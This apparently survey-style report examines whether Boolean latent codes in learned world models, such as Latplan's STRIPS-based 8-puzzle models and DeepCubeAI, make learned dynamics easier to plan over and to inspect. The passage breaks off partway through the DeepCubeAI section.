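# Boolean Latent Codes in Learned World Models: Do Explicit Bits Make Learned Dynamics Easier to Inspect and Plan Over?

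## What a Boolean latent state is and what it is supposed to offer

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A program can use one to plan without acting in the real environment, by trying actions on the model and comparing the predicted outcomes. When the observations are images, many world models first compress each image into a short vector, the latent state, and then learn how actions change that vector. The latent state often consists of real numbers, but in the systems this report covers it consists of bits, each 0 or 1, and is usually called a Boolean latent code.

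Researchers give two reasons for preferring bits. One is that a machine can plan over them more easily, because bit vectors are simple to compare, store and search. The other is that a person can more easily understand what the model has learned. A system can plan very well even if people can't read its learned dynamics.

### The 8-puzzle as pictures

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. A textbook search program solves the puzzle almost at once if it receives the position as a list of numbers, but the problem is much harder if it receives only pictures. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, scrambled the tiles of a photograph and required their system, Latplan, to find a solution with no built-in representation of tiles or grids. Bizzaro and Serafini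 (2026), in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, draw the tiles as handwritten digits in 88-by-88-pixel images and pick a new handwriting sample for every digit at every time step, so two pictures of the same position almost never match pixel for pixel.

A world model for this puzzle has two or three parts, each a neural network:

- The encoder maps an image x to a latent state: z = enc(x). Bizzaro and Serafini's encoder turns 7,744 pixels into 64 bits.
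- The predictor maps a latent state and an action (up, down, left or right) to the next latent state: z′ = pred(z, a).
- The decoder, which some systems omit, maps a latent state back to an image: x̂ = dec(z).

To look twenty moves ahead, the program encodes the current picture once and applies the predictor twenty times, first to the encoded picture and then to each new output. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "rollout" for a sequence that a model generates and "trajectory" for one recorded in the real environment.

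In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) set two conditions for what they call a faithful model. First, moving a tile and encoding the new picture must give the same latent state as encoding the old picture and applying the predictor. Second, two different states of the environment must never share a latent state.

### Four forms of latent state

| Form | Tiny example | What it is |
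|---|---|---|
| Continuous | (0.31, −1.20, 0.07) | a vector of real numbers |
| Boolean | (0, 1, 1, 0) | a vector of bits |
| Categorical | (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | two variables with three possible values each, written as one-hot vectors |
| Codebook | entry 2 of the table {(0.5, 0.1), (−0.9, 0.4), (0.2, −0.7)}, which is (−0.9, 0.4) | a vector chosen from a finite table |

The survey *World Models* (2026) traces continuous latent states from Ha and Schmidhuber's early system, which compressed video frames with an autoencoder, to PlaNet, whose latent dynamics combine a deterministic and a random part. Bizzaro and Serafini credit DreamerV2, a reinforcement learning agent, with introducing categorical codes to this line of work. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives IRIS as an example of the codebook form. IRIS represents images as entries from a learned table and predicts the next entries much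 as a language model predicts words.

The three discrete forms are closely related. A bit is a categorical variable with two values, and a variable with eight values carries as much information as three bits. A codebook lookup is a one-hot vector multiplied by a matrix whose columns are the codebook entries. The practical difference is that one can refer to individual bits, as in "bit 12 is on and bit 40 is off", whereas entry 317 of a codebook has no parts to refer to.

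How many bits does the puzzle need? A code of F bits has 2^F possible values, so giving every state in a set S its own code requires

F ≥ log₂ |S|.

Eight tiles and a gap fit into nine cells in 9! = 362,880 ways, but sliding moves can reach only half of these from any given start, which leaves 181,440 positions. Eighteen bits are enough in principle to give each position its own code, since they allow 262,144 codes, while seventeen allow only 131,072.

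Working systems use far more. Bizzaro and Serafini use 64 bits for the 8-puzzle, and a Latplan model of the larger 15-puzzle uses 200, where 44 would do. Asai and colleagues remark that the most compact code is hard to find and unnecessary. It is also undesirable because an 18-bit code acts like a serial number, which tells positions apart, but no single bit need relate to any single tile. A person writing a code by hand might instead use one bit for each statement of the form "cell i holds piece j". That takes 81 bits, many more than necessary, but every bit has a plain meaning. The drawback of spare capacity is that an encoder can use several codes for the same position. With 64 bits, trillions of codes are available per position, and the bound does not prevent this duplication.

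### How a network learns to output bits

A neural network computes with real numbers, so a designer who wants bits has to put a threshold at the end of the encoder. If the network produces the number a for one bit, then that bit, b, is 1 if a > 0 and 0 otherwise.

The threshold prevents the usual training by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For a weight that affects the loss only through the threshold, the chain rule gives this derivative a factor of db/da, which is 0 everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined. These weights therefore get a gradient of zero, and the encoder never improves. Asai and colleagues point out that training with real numbers and rounding them afterwards does not solve the problem for a model with a decoder, because the decoder has not been trained on inputs of exactly 0 and 1.

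The simplest repair goes back to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it the straight-through estimator. The forward pass keeps the threshold. The backward pass treats it as the identity function:

forward: b = 1 if a > 0, else 0
backward: ∂L/∂a is set equal to ∂L/∂b

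Suppose a = 0.3, so that b = 1, and the loss L has derivative 0.4 with respect to b, so lowering b would reduce the loss. The true derivative with respect to a is 0, but the estimator passes back 0.4. Training therefore lowers a over several steps until it crosses zero and the bit flips. Programmers often implement this by squashing a into a number p between 0 and 1 and writing p + stopgrad(b − p), where differentiation treats the stopgrad term as a constant. The expression has the value b and the derivative of p.

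The estimator is biased because it replaces the gradient of the actual loss with something else. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of such units but is not guaranteed to with more layers. It works well enough in practice that *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) still relies on a version of it. Authors use the name loosely. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, which substitutes a constant for the derivative, from an estimator derived mathematically for random bits.

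The main alternative replaces the bit during training with a noisy number between 0 and 1. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, call the two-valued case Binary Concrete. To draw a sample, take U uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and compute

L = log U − log(1 − U)
X = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log α + L)/λ))

Here L is random noise (no longer the loss), log α is the encoder's output, and λ is a temperature set by the designer. The formula is smooth, so gradients flow through it. As λ approaches 0, X approaches 0 or 1. For example, with log α = 1 and a noise value of 0.2, X ≈ 0.77 at a temperature of 1 and X ≈ 0.99999 at a temperature of 0.1. The chance that X exceeds 0.5 is α/(1 + α) at every temperature, about 73% in this example, so lowering the temperature doesn't change how often the bit rounds to 1. Latplan lowers the temperature step by step during training, then removes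 the noise and uses a plain threshold.

Neither method has replaced the other. Asai and colleagues chose Binary Concrete partly because, by their account, autoencoders with a straight-through threshold are less accurate. Agostinelli and Soltani trained their system DeepCubeAI with the straight-through estimator in *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search* (2024).

### What bits are meant to buy

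Four claims recur in this literature: a program can test two bit vectors for exact equality, rounding removes prediction errors, an action changes only a few bits, and bits can be used directly in logical formulas.

Exact equality is valuable for graph search. A puzzle is a graph whose nodes are positions and whose edges are moves, and a solution is a path from the start to the goal. Search algorithms such as A* explore outwards from the start and use a heuristic, an estimate of the number of moves left, to decide which node to expand next. A classic heuristic for sliding tiles is Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus columns between each tile's present cell and its goal cell, summed over all tiles. Since one move shifts one tile by one cell, the sum never exceeds the true number of moves. Heuristics with this property are called admissible, and *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural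 Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) lists Manhattan distance among the hand-crafted ones. A program can't compute Manhattan distance directly from learned bits, because nobody knows which bits record where a tile is, so it has to get its heuristic another way.

Search also depends on duplicate detection, which means recognising when a newly generated node has already been visited. From any position of the 8-puzzle there are between 0.8 and 1.6 billion sequences of twenty legal moves, but they lead to at most 181,440 different positions. A program without duplicate detection repeats the same work thousands of times, and Agostinelli and Soltani warn that in the worst case the waste grows exponentially with depth. Bits make the test trivial because two states are equal if all their bits match, and the vector can serve as a key in a hash table. Continuous vectors require a distance threshold,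 which misses repeats if it is too tight and merges different positions if it is too loose.

Exact comparison is useful only if the same position always yields the same bits, a property Asai and colleagues call symbol stability. If five bits of the code vary with the handwriting, one position can appear under 32 codes, and the hash table will treat them as 32 positions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition of a faithful model allows this. It forbids two positions from sharing a code, but search also needs each position to have only one code. During a search the encoder typically runs only on the start and goal pictures, so the predictor must also produce the same bits for a position regardless of the route taken to it.

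Rounding a predicted bit removes small errors before the next step. If the correct value is 1 and the predictor outputs 0.83, rounding restores exactly 1. Agostinelli and Soltani give the condition as an error below 0.5. A continuous predictor has no such correction, so small errors can build up over a rollout. Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the general idea that the form of the state matters. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, they found that categorical models of a Pac-Man-like game produced more valid rollouts than continuous ones, with less training compute. But when the error is above 0.5, rounding gives the wrong bit. An output of 0.46 for a bit that should be 1 becomes 0, and the rollout continues from the wrong state. Long rollouts are therefore reliable only if the predictor is almost perfect on every bit. If each of 64 bits went wrong independently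 once in 10,000 predictions, a rollout of 100 steps would be entirely correct only about 53% of the time.

Most actions alter a small part of the world, and Bizzaro and Serafini argue that they should therefore change only a few bits of the code. The natural measure of this change is Hamming distance, the number of places in which two bit vectors differ. In the hand-written 81-bit code, every move changes exactly four bits, because the gap and one tile each leave one cell and enter another. In an arbitrary 18-bit numbering, a move would flip about nine bits. Both codes are Boolean, so a Boolean code does not guarantee sparse changes, and a designer has to train for them. Bizzaro and Serafini add a penalty to the loss when a move flips too few or too many bits, for instance fewer than one or more than six.

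Hamming distance does not measure how many moves separate two positions. In the 81-bit code, swapping two numbered tiles while leaving the gap in place changes four bits, the same number as a single move, yet no sequence of moves can reach the resulting position from the original.

Finally, a bit can serve as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false, and classical planners take propositions as input. The STRIPS format they use describes an action by the bits it requires, the bits it turns on and the bits it turns off. For example, a transition from 0011 to 0101 turns the second bit on and the third bit off. A planner can derive heuristics from such descriptions without information about what any bit stands for, so the code's usefulness for planning is not evidence that a person can understand the model.

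### Three senses of "inspect"

Papers on world models call a latent state interpretable or easy to inspect on at least three different grounds.

The weakest is that a decoder can turn the state into a picture. Latplan depends on this because its intermediate states are, as Asai and colleagues write, "not interpretable for a human observer". The system decodes every state in a plan into an image, and a person can check that each step is a legal slide. This is a useful check on one plan, but continuous latent states can be decoded in the same way, so it is not a reason to prefer bits. The images also don't explain why the predictor produced those states.

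Another sense is that one can predict a known fact from the bits. The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to map the frozen encoder's latent states to labels the researcher already has. For the 8-puzzle, Bizzaro and Serafini fit a single linear layer that predicts the piece in each of the nine cells from the 64 bits. They apply it to both encoded states and states generated by the predictor. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract.

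Probing reveals little about the dynamics, though. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They used the true physical state as the latent state and added noise to the transitions. The noise did not affect the encoded states, so probes on them stayed perfect at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell as the rollouts got worse. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, similarly argues that researchers should not take good probe scores as evidence of good planning. Probes can also detect only properties that researchers have labeled.

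The most demanding sense is that a person can read the transition rule itself. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a grid world: if the agent is in cell (1,2), the action is "right" and there is no wall in cell (1,3), then the agent will be in cell (1,3) next. Anyone can check or change that rule, but people supplied both the names and the rules. The network learns only to recognise the named concepts in images, and the predictor has no trainable parts. The robotics tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a neural network classifies each symbolic Boolean fact as true or false and a transition model lists the preconditions and effects of each skill.

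Learned bits start out unlabeled, and the predictor that acts on them is usually an ordinary neural network. In Bizzaro and Serafini's 8-puzzle model, the predictor is a three-layer network that takes 64 bits and an action and outputs 64 numbers. One can test exactly whether two states are equal without knowing what rule connects one state to the next. Bizzaro and Serafini suggest that sparse changes might lead to readable update rules, but they leave the question to future work.

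## Latplan: turning images into a symbolic planning problem

After training, Latplan writes its learned dynamics to a text file of STRIPS actions instead of leaving them inside a neural network. An ordinary planner can load this file and a person can open it, so it can be used to test whether explicit bits make learned dynamics easier to plan over and to inspect. Asai and Fukunaga posted the first version in 2017, and Asai and colleagues then reworked the action learner several times. They number its versions AMA1 to AMA4+, where AMA stands for action model acquisition.

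### From image pairs to a planning file

Latplan learns from pairs of images that show the environment before and after one move, with no label for the move and no list of objects. For the 8-puzzle, Asai and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs, about half a percent of the 967,680 possible transitions. Latplan trains an encoder and a decoder on the images, along with networks that sort the moves into types and model what each type does. It then writes a domain file in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard input language of classical planners. The file declares the bits as propositions z0, z1, z2 and so on, and lists the actions.

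A user poses a problem by supplying a start image and a goal image. The encoder converts both to bit vectors, and Latplan puts these in a second PDDL file. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, then searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start vector to the goal vector. It uses only the two PDDL files, not the images or the networks. Latplan then replays the plan and decodes the bit vector after each action into an image.

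If s is the set of bits that are on, applying a STRIPS action gives

s′ = (s \ DEL) ∪ ADD

The action removes the bits in DEL from the set, adds the bits in ADD and leaves the rest unchanged. Its preconditions are the bits it requires to be on or off. Each action has a fixed ADD and DEL that do not depend on s. This restriction keeps action descriptions short, but it is hard to impose on a neural network.

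AMA1 avoids the difficulty by translating every image pair directly into an action. For the earlier transition from 0011 to 0101, with the bits numbered z0 to z3, the action requires z0 and z1 to be off and z2 and z3 to be on. Here s = {z2, z3}, DEL = {z2} and ADD = {z1}, so s′ = {z1, z3}, which is 0101. Because the preconditions specify every bit, the action applies in exactly one state. The planner can use only moves that appeared in the data, and a complete file for the 8-puzzle would need 483,840 actions just for the positions reachable from one start.

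A human modeller would write a far shorter description than Latplan's. Asai and Fukunaga give an example rule for sliding a panel up: if a cell is empty and panel p is in the cell below it, p and the gap swap places. The rule has variables for the column, the rows and the panel, so it covers every upward move on the board. Planning researchers call such a rule lifted. Latplan's actions have no variables, and each refers to particular bits.

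### When one position has several codes

A Binary Concrete autoencoder trained in the usual way reproduces images well, but Asai and colleagues found that its codes are unstable. Some bits change between two encodings of the same image, or when the image changes slightly. This happens because the code has more bits than it needs and the decoder learns to ignore the surplus. Reconstructions can therefore be good even when the code is unstable.

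Besides repeating work on the variants of a position, a planner can miss solutions. If a position has the code 0110 when a move leads into it and 0111 when a move leads out of it, the planner can reach 0110 but can't make the outgoing move, which requires 0111. The search space is then disconnected even though the puzzle allows the move. A program could decode and re-encode each state during the search to collect its variants, but that is slow, and standard planners can't do it.

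Because Latplan removes the Binary Concrete noise after training, identical images always get identical codes. Two slightly different images of the same position can still get different codes if the encoder's output for some bit is close to the threshold. The standard loss pushes the outputs for surplus bits towards that threshold.

The reason is a term that Latplan's loss contains in addition to the reconstruction error. Latplan uses a variational autoencoder, which pays a penalty when its latent state departs from a prior, a distribution that the designer fixes in advance. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the encoder turns a bit on with probability q and the prior turns it on with probability ε, then

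KL = q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The usual prior is Bernoulli(ε) with ε = 0.5, so the penalty is smallest at q = 0.5. If reconstruction depends on a bit, the reconstruction error outweighs the penalty and q moves towards 0 or 1. If the decoder doesn't need the bit, only the penalty affects q, so q moves to 0.5 and the bit's value becomes random.

Asai and colleagues use Bernoulli(0.1) instead. The formula can then be rewritten as

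KL = −H(q) + αq − log(1 − ε), with α = log((1 − ε)/ε)

where H(q) is the entropy, a measure of how random the bit is. For ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2, so the αq term pushes q towards 0. A surplus bit now settles near q = 0.1, and the threshold turns it into a steady 0. A useful bit can still be on, but at a higher price: the penalty is about 2.3 for a bit that is certainly on and 0.1 for one that is certainly off. The authors compare this to the closed-world assumption in logic, under which a statement counts as false until there is evidence for it.

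To test the remedy, they added noise to each image ten times and measured how much the bits varied. The bits varied less with the 0.1 prior than with the 0.5 prior, and fewer bits were effective, meaning that they changed at all across the test images. The overall training loss was about the same. Stability alone is not enough, since an encoder that always outputs zeros is perfectly stable but its output contains no information about the image.

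### Why a free-form predictor produces huge formulas

AMA2 was the first version that could generalise to unseen moves. One network takes the codes before and after a move and assigns the move a label from a fixed list. A second network predicts the later code from the earlier code and the label. The two train together, so each label comes to represent a recurring kind of change.

The second network is unrestricted, so any combination of the other bits can determine whether it turns on bit 12. A search program can run the network to list the successors of a state, but it cannot use the heuristics that planners derive from written action descriptions. Asai tried to convert such a network into PDDL with a random forest, a set of decision trees. The resulting PDDL files were too large for modern planners, which split every "or" in a condition into separate actions, making the number of actions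 grow exponentially.

Asai and colleagues use a cube to explain the cause. Each of its eight corners gets a three-bit code, assigned so that moving along an edge in the x direction always flips the first bit, moving in the y direction flips the second, and moving in the z direction flips the third. Three action labels then describe all twelve edges, or six labels if the two directions of travel are counted separately. If the same codes are shuffled among the corners, the graph stays the same, but parallel edges no longer flip the same bits. Their shuffled example needs nine labels, or eighteen with directions. Whether a short action model exists depends on how the encoder assigns codes to states. AMA2 trains the encoder first and then learns actions from its fixed codes, so nothing steers the encoder towards an orderly assignment.

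Kurutach, Tamar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN*, kept a free-form predictor and did without action descriptions. Their system trains a generator to produce realistic pairs of consecutive observations from a binary state s, its successor s′ and random noise. A second network tries to recover s and s′ from the generated pair, and the loss rewards it for succeeding, so the bits have to carry information about what can happen next. To produce s′, the system draws a vector a of random "action" bits and turns on each bit i of s′ with probability

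P(s′ᵢ = 1 | s, a) = sigmoid(MLP(s, a)ᵢ)

where MLP is an ordinary neural network. The vector a is only a source of variety and need not match any real action. For planning, the system treats every sufficiently probable transition as an edge in a graph and runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

In one test, a point moves between two rooms and needs a key to pass through the door. One learned bit came to mean "holding the key". Few learned bits in this literature have such an obvious meaning, but the task made this easy because the observation was already a short list of numbers, one of which recorded whether the point had the key. For images of a robot handling a rope, the authors switched to continuous states. Asai and colleagues object that a planner has to sample successor states from such a model, and a finite sample may miss a possible move.

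### Back-to-Logit

From AMA3 onwards, Latplan trains the encoder and the action learner together and restricts the predictor so that it can express only STRIPS effects. The obvious way is to have a network choose "add", "delete" or "leave" for each bit and apply the choice with logical operations, but Asai and colleagues found this extremely difficult to train. Their alternative, Back-to-Logit, does the arithmetic with real numbers and then returns to bits:

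z′ = threshold(m(z) + e(a))

The function m converts each bit to a real number, and the number for 1 is always larger than the number for 0. The vector e(a) holds one learned number per bit for action a and does not depend on z. During training, Binary Concrete replaces the threshold.

Suppose that m maps 0 to −1 and 1 to +1 for some bit. If the action's number for this bit is +3, the sums are 2 and 4, and the bit ends up on, whatever it was before. If the number is −3, the bit ends up off. If it is 0.2, the sums are −0.8 and 1.2, and the bit keeps its value. No number can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0, because adding the same amount to both cannot reverse their order. This is the core of the paper's theorem that, if the predicted codes match the encoded ones, each action either adds a given bit, deletes it or leaves it unchanged. To read these effects out of the trained network, Latplan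 applies the action to a vector of all zeros to see which bits it turns on, and to a vector of all ones to see which it turns off.

In practice m is batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and rescales its input. Training can occasionally make the scale factor of a bit negative, so that 0 maps to a larger number than 1. An action can then flip that bit, which STRIPS does not allow. Latplan therefore splits the action into one version for when the bit is on and one for when it is off. An action with five such bits becomes 2⁵ = 32 actions. In most environments the increase was small, but in the model with the best training loss for Sokoban, a box-pushing game, about 1,100 learned actions grew to more than 47,000.

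Even without this fault, the restriction greatly increases the number of actions needed for LightsOut, a game in which pressing a light on a five-by-five grid toggles it and its direct neighbours. A STRIPS model with one bit per light needs a separate action for every on/off pattern of the lights that each button affects. That comes to 512 actions for the 25 buttons, while Latplan learned 941.

Back-to-Logit provides effects but not preconditions. AMA3+ finds the preconditions by collecting all the states in which an action occurred and keeping the bits that always had the same value. This misses any condition that relates one bit's value to another's. For example, if an action occurs only when z2 and z3 are off and z4 is on, or when all three are reversed, each bit varies across the examples, so the method drops all three.

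AMA4+ instead learns preconditions as effects backward in time. It adds a second Back-to-Logit network, which receives the later state and the action and predicts the earlier state. If this network always sets a bit to 1 for an action, that bit is a positive precondition and must be on before the action; if it always sets the bit to 0, the bit must be off. Ordinary STRIPS actions can't always be run backward, because an action that turns a bit on without requiring anything of it could have started with the bit at either 0 or 1. Latplan removes this ambiguity by allowing only three cases: the bit was on, the bit was off, or the action did not change it. Both networks share one encoder and one set of action labels, so training has to find codes and actions that work in both directions.

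### Planning results

Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on seven sets of 40 problems. The environments were the 8-puzzle with handwritten digits (once with a fixed goal and once with random goals), a 15-puzzle made from a photograph of a mandrill, LightsOut, a visually distorted LightsOut, a rendered scene of stacked blocks and one level of Sokoban. Half of the problems in each set started 7 steps from the goal and half started 14 steps away. In the blocks scene these were random steps, so the shortest plan could be shorter. Fast Downward had ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

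A plan can be correct according to the PDDL file and still be impossible in the real puzzle, so the authors wrote a checker for each environment to examine the decoded pictures. In the table, "found" counts plans that are correct according to the file, "valid" counts those that passed the checker, and "optimal" counts valid plans of the shortest possible length. The optimal column leaves out the blocks scene.

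| Action learner and search method | Found | Valid | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA3+, merge-and-shrink | 213 | 213 | 98 |
| AMA4+, merge-and-shrink | 270 | 256 | 167 |
| AMA4+, no heuristic | 254 | 247 | 158 |
| AMA4+, landmark-cut | 227 | 213 | 124 |
| AMA4+, LAMA | 226 | 212 | 55 |

Learned preconditions helped most in the environments where AMA3+ had failed. With merge-and-shrink, valid plans rose from 1 to 33 in the blocks scene and from 14 to 39 in Sokoban, but fell from 40 to 32 on the mandrill puzzle. Invalid plans also appeared where AMA3+ had produced none.

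Merge-and-shrink estimates distances by building a small, simplified copy of the state space. Landmark-cut looks for groups of actions from which every plan must use at least one. LAMA is a planner that tries to find a plan quickly, whatever its length. Researchers developed all three on models written by people. They also reduced the number of states the planner had to evaluate on learned bits, although Asai and colleagues had seen little reason in advance to expect them to work there. Merge-and-shrink also cut search time by about a factor of ten, but landmark-cut took so long per state that it was often slower than using no heuristic. This is good evidence that a planner can use the structure in the file. Asai and colleagues leave open whether the learned models resemble human ones or whether the heuristics work on models that don't.

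The choice of prior mattered less than the stability argument suggests, at least for AMA4+. With merge-and-shrink, the 0.1 prior gave 256 valid plans and the 0.5 prior gave 248. With noise added to the start and goal images, the counts were 238 and 236. The prior had a larger effect on plan length. On the 8-puzzle with a fixed goal, when models were chosen by their number of optimal plans, every valid plan was optimal under the 0.1 prior, compared with about 80% under the 0.5 prior. The planner also more often exhausted the search space without finding a solution under the 0.5 prior, which fits the prediction about disconnected spaces. This was a fairly mild test of stability, because Latplan's 8-puzzle uses a single fixed image for each digit.

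These counts are best cases. Each comes from whichever of the 30 configurations trained for that environment scored highest on the measure in question. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) shows how much the choice of configuration matters. Takata and Fukunaga trained 60 configurations of AMA4+ on the 8-puzzle and gave each the same 20 problems. Three configurations solved all 20 optimally, and 26 produced no valid plan. Choosing a good configuration requires a way to tell valid plans from invalid ones, and that takes a great deal of knowledge about the environment, which Latplan is meant to work without.

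### What a person finds in the file

Asai and colleagues do not claim that anyone can read the bits or the actions. But the file is plain text in a language designed for people to write, so we can compare it with a hand-written model. The hand-written model in the table uses the 81-bit code, with one bit for each combination of cell and piece. The gap can move in 24 ways (12 pairs of neighbouring cells, two directions each), and each move swaps it with one of eight tiles, which gives 24 × 8 = 192 actions.

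| 8-puzzle model | Hand-written | Latplan (AMA4+) |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in use | 81 | 225 |
| Actions | 192 | 1,665 |
| Preconditions per action | 2 | 59 |
| Effects per action | 4 | 59 |
| Bits that actually change per move | 4 | 7.5 |

The hand-written file has about 1,150 preconditions and effects across all its actions, and Latplan's has nearly 200,000. The Sokoban file has 47,495 actions with about 450 preconditions and effects each, or more than 21 million in total.

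Part of this bulk is harmless. Many bits are always off, and Latplan writes them into the preconditions and effects anyway. A script could delete them without affecting any plan, but this wouldn't reduce the number of actions. Fast Downward's clean-up step also kept more than 95% of the actions in every environment. If each bit described one tile in one cell, 192 actions would be enough. Latplan's much larger number suggests that sliding a tile changes different bits depending on where the other tiles are, as happens with the shuffled cube.

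Not knowing what the bits mean also limits the goals a user can specify. Asai and colleagues mention "tiles 0, 1 and 2 are in the correct places" as a goal Latplan can't yet handle. A hand-written model can express this goal with three propositions, but nobody knows which bits to list in Latplan's file, so the user has to supply a picture of one complete goal state. For the same reason, a user can't add a block to the scene by editing the file and has to train a new model.

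### Plans through impossible states

Invalid plans arise because many bit vectors correspond to no real state, and the learned actions can lead to them. A planner looking for a short path will go through these impossible states if that makes the path shorter. Takata and Fukunaga show a plan for the 8-puzzle in which one picture contains two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. A position in the real puzzle has at most four successors, but in their learned model the largest number of successors from a single state averaged 124.9 over 20 problems.

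Their remedy is to change the search and leave the model alone. For every state the planner evaluates, the program decodes the bits into an image and sorts the pixels by brightness into ten bins. It then compares the result with the goal image, which is known to be valid:

h(s) = Σ_b (H_goal[b] − H_s[b])² / H_goal[b]

Here H[b] is the number of pixels in bin b. Sliding a tile moves pixels without changing how many are dark or bright, so real positions score close to 0, while a duplicated or smudged tile raises the score. The planner prefers states with low scores. A second version uses the KL divergence between the two histograms.

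Replacing standard heuristics with the new ones raised the number of valid 8-puzzle plans from at most 9 of 20 to all 20, and A* still found the shortest plans. On a four-disc, four-peg Towers of Hanoi, where Latplan had mostly failed even though the puzzle has only 256 states, valid plans rose from at most 2 of 20 to all 20. On the mandrill puzzle they rose from 15 to 20, but the average search took 8.3 hours because the program had to decode an image for every state. The gain on the 8-puzzle depends on the model used. These results came from a 50-bit model, and some 300-bit models solved all 20 problems without the new heuristics. The method also assumes that moves preserve overall brightness, which is not true in LightsOut, where every move turns lights on or off.

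Takata and Fukunaga first tried to measure plausibility directly from the bits, but failed. Their program has to convert the bits back into pictures to detect an impossible state, as a person would have to, whereas in the hand-written code, checking for two zeros takes one line.

### Successors

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, reverse Latplan's order of work. Their system first trains a network to give each image a discrete code and to predict the next code from the action, without reconstructing any images. The distinct codes become the nodes of a graph, and the recorded moves become its edges. Only then does a constraint solver choose a bit vector for every node and a STRIPS action for every move. The solver has to satisfy three conditions:

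- an action's preconditions hold wherever someone performed it;
- its effects lead to the recorded next state;
- its preconditions fail at nodes where the data show other actions but not this one.

The solver may break the last two conditions, but it minimizes these violations first, then the number of effects, and then the number of preconditions. It therefore searches directly for an orderly labelling of the cube, whereas Latplan relies on gradient descent to find one. A classifier then learns to predict the chosen bits from new images.

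The network gave 111 different codes to 71 real arrangements in photographs of a table with movable objects, another instance of the symbol stability problem. The solver merged the codes into 71 bit vectors. Planning with the resulting actions succeeded on every test problem, compared with 93.5% for a search over the unmerged graph. In a simulated version of the table, success fell on longer problems even though the actions reproduced every recorded move.

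The system also outperformed Latplan, but the comparison used the AMA3 version, which lacks the backward network for preconditions. The environments were small, with 16 to 101 states, and the method assumes the data cover the states and moves a problem requires. Unlike Latplan, it also needs an identifier for each action. A person has a much smaller file to read, with 9 bits and 18 actions for the blocks environment. But the bits have no names, and a new object still requires new training data.

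Other researchers get readable rules by supplying the vocabulary themselves. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) calls Latplan's models "propositional and uninterpretable" and learns lifted rules about objects instead. Its system receives sequences of images without action labels. It is also given the predicate names (for relations such as "block x is on block y"), the action names and parameters, and a full symbolic description of the first and last state of each sequence. From this it has to work out what each image shows, which action took place, and what each action requires and changes.

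Neural networks trained on this task alone tend to produce explanations that are consistent but wrong. For example, picking up a block from the table looks much like lifting it off another block. The system therefore regularly passes three or four sequences to an optimisation program, which finds the logically consistent explanation closest to the networks' current predictions. The networks then train on that explanation. In all the environments tested, including the 8-puzzle, the learned rules matched the true ones except for the names of actions and parameters. The rules contain variables, so they also apply to problems with a different number of objects.

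The two systems solve different problems, so the comparison does not show that Latplan's bits were badly learned. Xi and colleagues' rules are readable because people chose the words before training. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends this kind of learning to images that show only part of the state, but its learner also observes the actions and still needs a symbolic description of the final state. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) gets its vocabulary from pretrained vision-language models. Each predicate has a name, a list of the objects it applies to and a classifier that decides whether it holds, and a PDDL planner uses the resulting actions. These names also come from human language, not from the environment's dynamics.

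## Searching over bit vectors: Rubik's Cube puzzles and Atari games

Latplan has to express its learned dynamics as STRIPS actions, and some environments, such as LightsOut, fit that form badly. Agostinelli and Soltani's DeepCubeAI also represents states as bits, but it doesn't produce a readable PDDL file. Instead, a search program runs an ordinary neural network to predict where each move leads. Agostinelli and Soltani argue that general-purpose planners often fail on puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, and that researchers can't always learn a PDDL model from data.

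DeepCubeAI uses 400 bits to represent each position of the cube, although 66 would be enough to number all of the roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Its input for each position is a pair of 32 by 32 pixel colour images that together show all six faces. Its only data from the real puzzle are 300,000 recorded random moves.

### Training the encoder and predictor together

The last layer of the encoder outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The system rounds these to bits and uses the straight-through estimator in the backward pass. A decoder turns the bits back into images, and the reconstruction loss L_r is the squared difference between those images and the originals. The predictor takes the current bits and an action and outputs 400 numbers between 0 and 1.

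Let e be the bits that the encoder gives for the next image, and p the predictor's output before rounding. The prediction loss has two halves:

L_m = ½‖e − stopgrad(round(p))‖² + ½‖p − stopgrad(e)‖²

The first half moves the encoder's bits towards the prediction, and the second moves the prediction towards the encoder's bits. Suppose that e = 1 and p = 0.8 for some bit. The rounded prediction is 1, so the first half is zero and doesn't change the encoder, while the second half pushes p closer to 1. If p = 0.3 instead, the rounded prediction is 0, so the first half moves the encoder's bit towards 0 while the second moves the prediction towards 1. The first half therefore changes the code only where the predictor gets a bit wrong, which favours codes that are easy to predict.

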